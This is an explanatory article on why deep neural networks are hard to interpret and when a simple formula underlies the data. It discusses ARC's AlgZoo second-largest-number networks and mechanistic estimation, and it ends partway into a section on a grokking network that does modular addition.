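# Why deep networks are hard to interpret, and when a simple equation exists behind the data

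## What makes a network unreadable, and what counts as a simple formula

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps, arranged in layers that each work on the results of the layer before. For example, it might take the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and output a score for "cat", or take the positions of some planets and output their accelerations. A training procedure automatically adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, until the outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of examples. The trained network often predicts very well, but people call it a black box because training produces a long table of numbers and no rule that anyone can read.

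Some of the problems that people train networks on have a short equation behind them, such as Newton's law of gravity. Nobody knows of one for telling cats from dogs, and there may not be one. So a network called a "black box" may have learned a simple law in a form we can't read, or it may be complicated because the problem is. Telling these cases apart requires some care about what "simple", "formula" and "readable" mean.

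### A network is already a formula

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. For inputs 3 and 5, the sum is 6 − 5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is 1.5. For inputs 1 and 5, the sum is −2.5, so the output is 0. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs but have different weights, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Depth is the number of layers. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

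Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, write the whole network in one line:

$$f(x) = \sigma_n A_n \cdots \sigma_2 A_2\, \sigma_1 A_1\, x$$

Each $A_i$ stands for the weighted sums and biases of one layer and each $\sigma_i$ for its activation function, and they are applied from right to left. Anyone who has the parameters can put in an $x$ and work out the answer by hand. The network is therefore a formula in the ordinary sense, finite and explicit, and it describes the network exactly, if not the world. The difficulty is in reading it. Aréchiga, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Understanding of Scientific Experiments with End to End Symbolic Regression*, write that scientists have no practical way to look into the network and connect what it has learned to the rest of a theory.

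### The black-box argument

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, use "black box" for a model that people cannot comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. This section covers only the first meaning. The claim that people cannot comprehend networks rests on four premises: networks have a great many parameters, they apply many steps in sequence, they let every input interact with every other, and their individual parameters have no meaning. All four are true of most networks, but it is less clear how strongly each one supports the claim.

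Deep networks are hard to read partly because they have so many parameters. The largest language models have around a trillion, and a person who looked at one per second would need about 32,000 years to see them all. But a large number of parameters is poor evidence that a network computes something complicated. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained ten-layer networks, forty units wide, on problems with only seven yes/no inputs. Such a network has more than 13,000 parameters, but seven yes/no inputs can combine in only 128 ways, so a table of 128 yes/no answers describes everything the network can do.

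Composition does more damage, and an example with an unusual bend shows how. Suppose that each unit squares its sum. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) calls these polynomial networks, because their outputs are polynomials in the inputs, that is, sums of terms such as $3x^2y$. With two inputs and one unit per layer, a first layer might compute $(x+2y+1)^2$, which multiplies out to six terms. A second layer that adds 1 and squares again gives

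$$\left((x+2y+1)^2+1\right)^2,$$

which multiplies out to 15 terms, and a third layer of the same kind gives 45. Every squaring doubles the degree, the highest total power in any term, so $d$ layers give degree $2^d$. A polynomial of degree up to $D$ in $n$ inputs can have $(n+D)!/(n!\,D!)$ terms. For ten inputs and ten units per layer, with one weighted sum at the end, the two ways of writing the same function compare as follows.

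| Layers | Degree | Terms when multiplied out, at most | Parameters in the nested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 121 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 | 231 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 | 341 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,311,735 | 451 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,471,442,973 | 561 |

Each extra layer adds 110 parameters to the nested form, while two extra layers take the multiplied-out form from 43,758 terms to about 1.47 billion. (A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so the growth is instead in the number of straight pieces that make up its function.) Depth is thus a very compact notation, and undoing it makes a network much larger, just as it makes a formula much longer. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output, needs $2^n$ units to multiply $n$ numbers together, or 1,024 units for ten numbers. A deep network can multiply the ten numbers in pairs, which takes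 nine multiplications of little more than four units each.

A nested formula can be easy to read, as the two-layer formula above is. Nesting is also common in science. Kinetic energy depends on speed, which depends on distance and time, and this is easy to follow because the reader already understands speed. In a trained network, the intermediate quantities usually have no names, so a reader who wants to know how the third input affects the output has to trace it through all of them.

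Interaction among inputs is easiest to see by looking at models that forbid it. In a generalised additive model each input has a curve of its own, and the prediction is the sum of the curves' heights (sometimes after a fixed rescaling):

$$s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \cdots + s_p(x_p).$$

A model that ignores interactions between its inputs can be drawn as one curve per input, so a reader can look at ten inputs one at a time. Marcinkevičs and Vogt report that this is the usual reason for calling such models intelligible. Pairs of inputs are still manageable, since a heat map can show the joint effect of two, and ten inputs make 45 pairs. But they also make 120 triples, which no flat picture shows well, and an ordinary network mixes all ten inputs in its first layer. Interactions make a model hard to read when there are many of them and they follow no pattern. In Newton's law of gravitation, every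 input interacts with every other, because the effect of doubling one mass depends on the other mass and on the distance, yet schoolchildren read the formula without trouble.

A reader can learn little from the value of a single weight by itself, partly because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of forty units has about $8 \times 10^{47}$ such orderings. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) counts this lack of a unique solution among the reasons deep models are opaque. One neuron may also take part in representing several concepts, which is called superposition. Weights can be hard to interpret even in simpler models.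 Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that in a linear model predicting flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

Together, the premises make a good case that nobody will understand a large network by going through its parameters one by one or by multiplying it out, but they give very little evidence about whether the function it computes is complicated.

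### Three questions

The argument sounds stronger than it is because it runs together three questions that have separate answers.

1. Is the target function simple? The target function is the true relation between inputs and output in the problem. (Where the recorded inputs do not settle the outcome, the leftover variation is noise, and no formula in those inputs will predict it.)
2. Is the learned function simple? The learned function is the relation that the trained network in fact computes, right or wrong.
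3. Is the mechanism readable? The mechanism is the series of internal steps by which the network gets from input to output.

Mingard and colleagues' experiment shows that the function a network learns can differ from the target. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then checked its answers on the other 64. The training examples are consistent with $2^{64}$ functions, about 18 billion billion, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency towards some kinds of function when the data allow several. Mingard and colleagues varied this bias by changing the spread of the random numbers from which training starts. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. Across 1,000 training runs for each target, networks with a strong bias towards simplicity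 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a weaker bias typically learned a more complex one. Even a formula that describes a network perfectly may therefore not hold for the world.

A network's mechanism can be hard to read even when the target function and the learned function are both simple. Lin and colleagues show how four units with almost any smooth nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ can multiply two numbers $u$ and $v$. The units compute $\sigma(u+v)$, $\sigma(-u-v)$, $\sigma(u-v)$ and $\sigma(-u+v)$; the network adds the first two, subtracts the others and rescales. For small $u$ and $v$, nearly everything cancels except $uv$. The learned function is then practically identical to the target, but nothing in the weights looks like multiplication, and a reader has to know the algebraic trick to recognise it. A mechanism can also be easy to read when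 the function has no short formula, as with a telephone directory, where one looks up the name and reads off the number.

### A formula in terms of what?

When people ask for "an equation" they usually want a closed-form expression: a finite formula built from an agreed list of operations, such as addition, powers, sine and logarithm. The trouble is in the word "agreed". Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, go through half a dozen definitions and conclude that the notion varies with the community and the era. Their example of the pendulum is a good one. For small swings, a pendulum of length $L$ under gravity $g$ has the period $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, which everyone accepts as closed. For a swing of any size, where $\alpha$ is the largest angle, the exact period is

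$$4\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\;K\!\left(\sin\frac{\alpha}{2}\right),$$

where $K$ is the complete elliptic integral, a function that Gauss and Legendre already knew how to compute quickly. With $K$ on the list, the pendulum has a short exact formula. With only the buttons of a school calculator, it has no exact formula of any finite length that works for every angle. The pendulum is the same in both cases.

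Changing the list can also leave every formula expressible and alter only the lengths. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, shows that one operation,

$$\operatorname{eml}(x,y) = e^x - \ln y,$$

together with the number 1, is enough to build everything on a scientific calculator. The logarithm, for instance, is $\operatorname{eml}(1,\operatorname{eml}(\operatorname{eml}(1,x),1))$. From the inside out, the steps give $e-\ln x$, then $e^e/x$, then $e-(e-\ln x)$, which is $\ln x$. No list could be much shorter, and the formulas are dreadful. Adding two numbers takes 19 symbols and multiplying them takes 17, against three in ordinary notation. The average of two numbers takes more than 27; the exhaustive search gave up at that length, and an automatic translation of the usual formula came to 287. So "this function has a short formula" is an unfinished sentence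 until somebody names the operations. For most scientific purposes the school-calculator list is a sensible default, with a special function or two where a field uses them daily.

### What a person can read

A closed-form formula may still be useless to a reader. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. In a second sense, every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A readable formula is therefore short and made of familiar parts. "Reasonable time" is vague, but it still rules out very long formulas. A sum of 200 terms, each a coefficient times an input, fails this test. It uses only primary-school arithmetic, but it has 799 symbols, and nobody can hold it in mind or say at a glance what it will do. Lipton concludes that a big enough linear model, or a deep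 enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

There is some evidence on what people find hard. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected answers from 334 people who had to estimate a formula's output or say how it behaves, for example whether it stays within bounds. They scored formulas by the share of right answers, weighted by how confident people were, and fitted this rule:

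$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

The score is a percentage, $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations outside ordinary arithmetic (sines, roots, powers), and $n_c$ the number of times one of those sits directly inside another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while wrapping a sine in another sine lowers it by 8.6. Nesting therefore made formulas harder to read for the people surveyed by nearly ten times as much as length did, which fits the suspicion that depth makes networks hard to read more than size does. The rule is rough. It accounts for about half of the variation in the scores, the formulas were all small, and many of the respondents came from universities or a mathematics forum. Virgolin and colleagues also assumed, rather than found in the survey, that a formula with more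 than 100 symbols is "definitely" unreadable.

Researchers who search for formulas by computer mostly use cruder measures. *GENSR* (2026) counts symbols, and *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) finds no consensus on how to calculate size, complexity or simplicity, or even on whether they are the same thing. The audience also matters. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) simplifies even single-term equations for financial decisions into scorecards and tallies. Among its 36 respondents, the preferred version varied with professional background.

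### Short formulas are exceptional

Most yes/no functions of many inputs have no short formula, because there are far more functions than short formulas. Five yes/no inputs can combine in 32 ways, and a function assigns a yes/no answer to each combination, so there are $2^{32}$ functions, a little over four billion. Ten inputs can combine in 1,024 ways, which gives $2^{1024}$ functions, or about $10^{308}$. An alphabet of ten symbols gives only $10^{100}$ strings of 100 symbols, so at most one in $10^{208}$ of these functions has a formula of that length. The true fraction is smaller, since most of the strings are meaningless and many of the rest express the same function. The shortage appears only as inputs are added, since with five inputs there are already more strings of ten symbols than functions. Lin and colleagues measure the same problem in bits. A typical yes/no function of $n$ inputs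 takes $2^n$ bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe when $n$ is above 260.

Allowing for some error, as science usually does, doesn't change the picture much. At most about $10^{144}$ functions of ten inputs agree with a given formula on 90 per cent of the cases, so all the 100-symbol formulas together come that close to no more than $10^{244}$ functions out of $10^{308}$. Simple formulas are also rare for continuous quantities. Borwein and Crandall note that even under their very liberal definition almost no numbers have a closed form, because the finite formulas can be put in a single endless list and no such list can include all the numbers.

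A short formula therefore needs a reason to exist. Sometimes the reason is that people made the rule, as with addition. In physics, it involves features such as symmetry and the fact that forces act locally. Without such a reason, it is sensible to assume at first that no short formula exists, however well a network predicts. A network's success shows that the problem has some structure, because a learner that picked at random among the functions consistent with Mingard and colleagues' 64 training examples did no better than chance on the rest. But structure here means that the list of answers compresses well, and it may do so for reasons that no short combination of sines and powers can express.

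### Searching for the formula

Symbolic regression uses a computer to search for such a formula. The user supplies data and a list of allowed operations, and the program tries expressions built from those operations, adjusting both the shape of the formula and its constants. Many programs imitate evolution by keeping a population of candidate formulas, altering and recombining them at random, and retaining the ones that do well. Programs can't judge formulas by accuracy alone, because a long enough formula will fit any finite set of data, including its noise. They therefore often return an accuracy-complexity front, the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and shortness, and someone still has to choose one. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for studying DNA sequences, chooses the formula on the front that best predicts data kept out of the search. *Complex Equation Learner*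 (2026) warns that quite different expressions may fit the same data equally well, so it also tests formulas outside the range of the data that produced them. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their length, so a formula may exist without any program finding it. Odrzywołek tried to recover formulas made of nested eml operations using the kind of gradual adjustment that trains a network. From random starting points, the method always succeeded when the nesting was two deep, about a quarter of the time at three or four, and less than one time in a hundred at five. At six it failed in all 448 attempts, although runs that started close to the right answer found it every time.

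## Small networks that find the second-largest number

Finding the position of the second-largest number in a list is a simple task, so if a network trained on it is hard to interpret, the difficulty must come from the network. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on one of four simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the second-largest number and describes three networks in detail, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters. It believes it more or less understands the first two but has not managed to understand the third.

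The target function is simple by most standards. If "maximum" and "minimum" are on the list of allowed operations, the second-largest value has a short formula:

$$\min_i\ \max_{j\neq i}\ x_j$$

One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn, find the largest of the rest, and take the smallest of these maxima. For the list 3, 8, 5, the maxima are 8, 5 and 8, and the smallest is 5. The network has to output that number's position in the list.

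All three networks are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and apply the same layer at every step. Between steps the network keeps a few values, one per unit, called the hidden state. At each step it updates them by

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + w\,x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the new number, $h_t$ is the old state, and $W$ and $w$ are weights. After the last number, a weighted sum of the state gives a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. The largest of the three networks has 16 units and reads ten numbers, so it needs 16 weights for the input, 256 for the state and 160 for the scores, 432 in all. It has the parameters of a shallow network and a depth of ten. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from the standard bell curve, centred on zero.

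| Parameters | Units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about one error in 13,000 | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 units |

### Ten parameters, six regions

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare $x_0$ with $x_1$. ARC's hand-built weights do this perfectly. After the first number, the two units hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. One of these is always zero, and the first minus the second is $x_0$ whatever its sign. The second step subtracts this difference from $x_1$, leaving $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ in one unit and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$ in the other. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which is $x_1-x_0$, and the score for the second position is $x_0-x_1$.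 With inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 is.

The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less tidy and the cancellations aren't exact. ARC therefore worked out what it does in each region of inputs separately. As long as the same ReLU units stay active (above zero), each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The network has no biases, so multiplying both inputs by the same positive number never switches a unit on or off. This means the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, three with positive $x_0$ and three with negative. In each wedge, the second score minus the first is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and depend on the wedge.

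A perfect network would change its answer exactly on the line $x_0=x_1$. Four of the wedges lie entirely to one side of that line, and comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ is enough to show that the network is always right there. The line runs through the other two wedges, where the network's accuracy depends on how closely $a_0$ matches $a_1$. ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the network's dividing line by about 1/4,096 of a radian, which leaves two slivers of wrong answers, one on each side of the origin, that together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full $2\pi$. Random inputs from the bell curve are equally likely to fall in any direction, so the network should make about one error in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$ tries, or one in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

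### An explanation as a prediction

ARC calls an accuracy figure a mechanistic estimate if it is deduced from the network's parameters rather than inferred from test runs. ARC holds that explaining why a trained network performs well amounts to producing such an estimate. But a bad estimate is easy to produce. If a network chooses among ten positions, someone could deduce an accuracy of 10 per cent without examining its parameters. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

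One way to judge an estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with random sampling, which runs the network on random lists and counts the right answers. The estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as sampling would get with the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to match.

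The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much the explanation leaves to chance. A check that could have gone either way adds one bit. A check that would succeed by chance once in 2,048 times adds 11 bits, since $2^{11}=2{,}048$, and anything that follows from earlier steps adds nothing. ARC checked the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of four weights was larger or smaller than one (14 bits), compared the coefficients in four wedges (4 bits), and found the coefficients nearly equal in the other two (22 bits). The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the parameters. Nobody has an exact figure for that number, so even the clearest case of full understanding rests partly on judgement. ARC argues that 40 is plausible because training probably had to make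 both pairs of coefficients nearly equal.

The 32-parameter network has four units and takes three steps, so it has twelve on-off switches and up to 4,096 combinations of them, though many never occur. At this size, ARC no longer regards checking every region as an adequate explanation. It instead used approximate symmetries, which are parts of the network that behave almost alike, so that one calculation can replace several. The resulting estimates are roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but it is less sure than with the smaller one.

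### How one pair of neurons keeps a maximum

With 16 units and ten steps there are 160 switches and up to $2^{160}$ combinations, about $10^{48}$, so ARC looked for units whose values mean something. It found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that take almost nothing from the other units. After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 and −1, and they follow these rules:

$$h_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4), \qquad h_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4).$$

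Here $x$ is the new number and the dashes mark the updated values. The key to reading them is an identity:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b)-b.$$

Both sides equal $a-b$ if $a$ is larger, and zero otherwise. The sum $s=h_2+h_4$ is never negative because neither value can be, so the first rule stores $s$ in neuron 2. By the identity, the second rule puts $\max(x,s)-s$ in neuron 4. The new sum is therefore $s+\max(x,s)-s=\max(x,s)$. Since the sum starts at zero, it equals the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers have been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

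| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the newest number. Neuron 6 holds nearly the same thing, except that its maximum leaves out the number before the newest. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that, and it does so by a neat cancellation. Let $p$ be the last number read, $M$ the running maximum, and $L$ the maximum that leaves out the number before $p$. Neurons 2 and 4 add up to $M$, neuron 6 holds $L-p$ and neuron 7 holds $M-p$. When a new number $x$ arrives, neuron 1 adds the first three, subtracts the fourth and subtracts $x$:

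$$M+(L-p)-(M-p)-x = L-x.$$

The ReLU then turns $L-x$ into $\max(L,x)-x$. Together, the five neurons are perfectly legible to someone who knows the identity.

The formula for the second-largest value uses these "leave-one-out" maxima. ARC extended the pattern by hand into a network with 22 units, which computes all ten maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. This readable version is more accurate than the trained network but considerably larger, with 726 parameters in the same layout. The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot be using the same scheme unit for unit, and ARC has found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of its units. Most of the 11 remaining units have dense connections to the others, so there are no more isolated groups to pick out. The weights of 0, 1 and −1 are also approximations, and their errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated.

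Two readers on the forum LessWrong have taken the analysis somewhat further, though neither explained the whole network. Keane found that setting every number except the two largest to zero makes the network 100 per cent accurate. This suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers, which an ideal method would ignore. Keane also observed that once one knows which units are active at each step, all the steps reduce to a single weighted sum that ordinary linear methods can handle. The other reader closely fitted the activity of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared.

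A network isn't hard to interpret just because it is small and recurrent. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automatically turned small recurrent networks into Python programs on 32 of 62 simple tasks. Their method converts the network into a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained recurrent networks with as few as two units to add binary numbers, and proved that some of them never make an error on numbers of any length. Binary addition suits this kind of analysis because, between steps, the network only has to store whether to carry a one. A network that finds the second-largest number has to store quantities that can take any value, and small inaccuracies in them can change the answer. Researchers have also had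 more success with networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### Is the standard too strict?

ARC's standard is stricter than the one most readers would apply. "It subtracts one number from the other and looks at the sign" is a good explanation of the ten-parameter network, and few people would reject it for omitting the network's one error in every 13,000 answers. Sampling is also hard to beat on such small networks. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take some 29 million, which is very little work for a computer. Those runs would typically give the network's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. An explanation that takes a lot of calculation to put the accuracy at "about 95 per cent" fails the test, however illuminating it is.

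The standard is also looser than human readability in one respect, because ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, so long as an algorithm can use it to make estimates. Someone could therefore meet ARC's challenge without making the 432-parameter network any easier for people to read. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". So the unmet challenge is fairly weak evidence that the mechanism is unreadable, and the 11 units that nobody has fully explained are better evidence.

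A numerical test is still useful because it catches explanations that merely sound right. The account in terms of leave-one-out maxima is elegant and true of several neurons, but it leads to a design that is 99 per cent accurate, while the actual network is only 95.3 per cent accurate. The account also doesn't show which lists the network gets wrong.

### Depth and the number of pieces

Reading a network region by region worked for six wedges and was already inadequate for the 32-parameter network. The reason is that each layer can multiply the number of regions. A network with one input shows how. Two ReLU units can compute

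$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right),$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Its graph between 0 and 1 has two straight pieces. Suppose that the next layer applies the same function to the result. Each of the two pieces covers the full range from 0 to 1, so each one now produces its own climb and fall, which makes four pieces. Ten such layers have 20 units and give 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units could give at most 21.

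In 2014 Guido Montúfar and three colleagues proved a general version of this in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. With $n_0$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n$ ReLU units each, where $n$ is at least $n_0$, a suitable choice of weights gives at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{(L-1)\,n_0} \sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{j}$$

pieces. (The half-brackets mean rounding down.) For two inputs and eight units per layer, four layers can produce at least 151,552 pieces and eight layers about 9.9 billion. The eight-layer network has only 537 parameters if it has one output, not many more than ARC's. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, all of them fit into about 17,000 bits, so an explanation that spent even one bit on each piece would be hundreds of thousands of times longer than the network. ARC gives essentially this reason for not counting piece-by-piece checking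 as understanding in deep networks.

The theorem describes networks with the best-chosen weights. Real networks have far fewer pieces, as Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in two 2019 papers, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. In a network with random starting weights, the average number of pieces that a straight line through the input space crosses grows in proportion to the number of units, regardless of how many layers they are in. In their experiments, the counts did not grow sharply during training either. For two inputs, the total is roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 2,000 for the eight-layer network above, compared with a possible 9.9 billion.

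This is a good reply to the claim that deep networks are wildly complicated functions, but it doesn't make it practical to read a network piece by piece. The exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's estimate rises with the number of inputs, and for ten inputs and 160 units the estimate is about $3\times10^{15}$ pieces. The estimate may not hold for ARC's recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every step, but the true number would have to be many billions of times smaller before anyone could examine the pieces one by one.

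A function with many pieces can still be easy to describe, though. "Apply $T$ ten times" covers all 1,024 pieces of the example. Depth makes it impractical to understand a network by listing cases, and the alternative is to find intermediate quantities worth naming, as ARC did with the running maximum.

### Simple functions, and the cost of finding them

There is some reason to expect that short descriptions exist. Mingard and colleagues also studied what networks with seven yes/no inputs compute before training, when their parameters are random. For ordinary choices of the random parameters, simple functions are enormously more likely than complex ones. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but the chance of getting any particular function falls exponentially too, fast enough that the complex functions don't outweigh the simple ones. Mingard and colleagues argue that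 this bias persists through training and explains much of why large networks generalise. The evidence is strongest for tiny yes/no problems, where everything can be measured, and it concerns which function a network learns, not the mechanism that computes it.

Finding a short explanation may also be very hard even where one exists. Pablo Barceló and colleagues studied this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They asked how few inputs must change to flip a network's answer. A computer can work this out quickly for a single layer that just adds up weighted inputs. For networks with several layers the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes impractically long in the worst case as networks grow. They also asked which is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the answer whatever values the others take. This is harder still for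 deep networks, and it is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often recommend as the readable alternative.

Those questions concern single answers, whereas Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied mechanisms in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour by itself, like ARC's pair of neurons. They proved that many versions of the search for a smallest circuit are intractable, and that several remain so even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Some more modest goals are feasible. For example, a fast method can find a circuit that produces the behaviour and contains at least one part it needs to do so, though the circuit may not be the smallest.

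Worst-case results like these cover every possible network, including ones built to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks may be much easier. They could also be hard in ways the theorems don't capture, as ARC's network suggests. It has only 16 units, so a laptop could test all 65,536 subsets of them. But people still don't know what the units are for, and a search for the smallest sufficient set wouldn't reveal it. The theorems do rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast solution.

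ARC proposes watching a network during training and recording structure as it forms, because analysing the finished weights alone could be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. A researcher at ARC pointed out in June 2026 that someone could in principle scramble a network's weights in the same way.

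### Where the challenge stands

ARC's challenge for the 432-parameter network is to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, one can average the method's error over many copies of the network, each with enough random noise added to its weights to change its accuracy.

The clearest progress since then is on networks that nobody has trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of ordinary layered networks with random weights, without running the networks. Their method describes all the possible inputs together by their averages, spreads and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes these figures. It can also track finer statistics of how far the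 values depart from a bell curve. These departures are small in a wide random network because every unit adds up many unrelated contributions. For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did, but with eight layers its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

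The result does not carry over directly to the 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number, because that network is trained, narrow and recurrent, and the result covers none of these conditions. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular fine statistics can become important in a trained network, and a method that ignores them will then give wrong estimates. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than ordinary ones, even with random weights, because reusing the same weights lets structure build up from step to step.

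Depth remains a problem for random networks too. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on its methods. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like Wu and colleagues' a better chance.

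In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still said that matching sampling on the trained networks can be surprisingly hard. Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and announced the move in *Returning to ARC*. In the discussion below that post, ARC replied that explaining the AlgZoo networks "would be a huge milestone for us". Christiano's larger bet is that finding an explanation for a network need not be much harder than training the network, though he thinks this is less likely than not.

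One commenter on the same post reports calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, getting 95.3019 per cent, in perfect agreement with sampling. The code is private, and the commenter doesn't compare error with computation, which the challenge asks for. The perfect agreement is also a reason for doubt, because sampling is never exact, and it would take about 45 billion samples to bring its typical error down to the last digit given. One would expect perfect agreement if both figures came from the same set of test lists, but then the calculation would explain those lists without independently predicting the accuracy. The challenge still appears to be open.

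## A network that adds on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. A clock does this with $p=12$, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The rule is about as simple as finding the second-largest number. The best-known network that learns it has about 227,000 parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the network ARC has been unable to explain. A few lines of trigonometry nevertheless describe how it works, although by a looser standard of explanation than ARC's.

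In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network with $p=113$. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its inputs are labels that don't indicate, for example, that 5 comes after 4. The network first looks up a list of 128 numbers for each input. An attention layer then mixes the lists for $a$ and $b$, in proportions that can depend on the inputs, and passes the result to a layer of 512 ReLU units. Weighted sums of those units' outputs give the scores for the 113 possible answers.

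Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it grokking.

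### Adding angles

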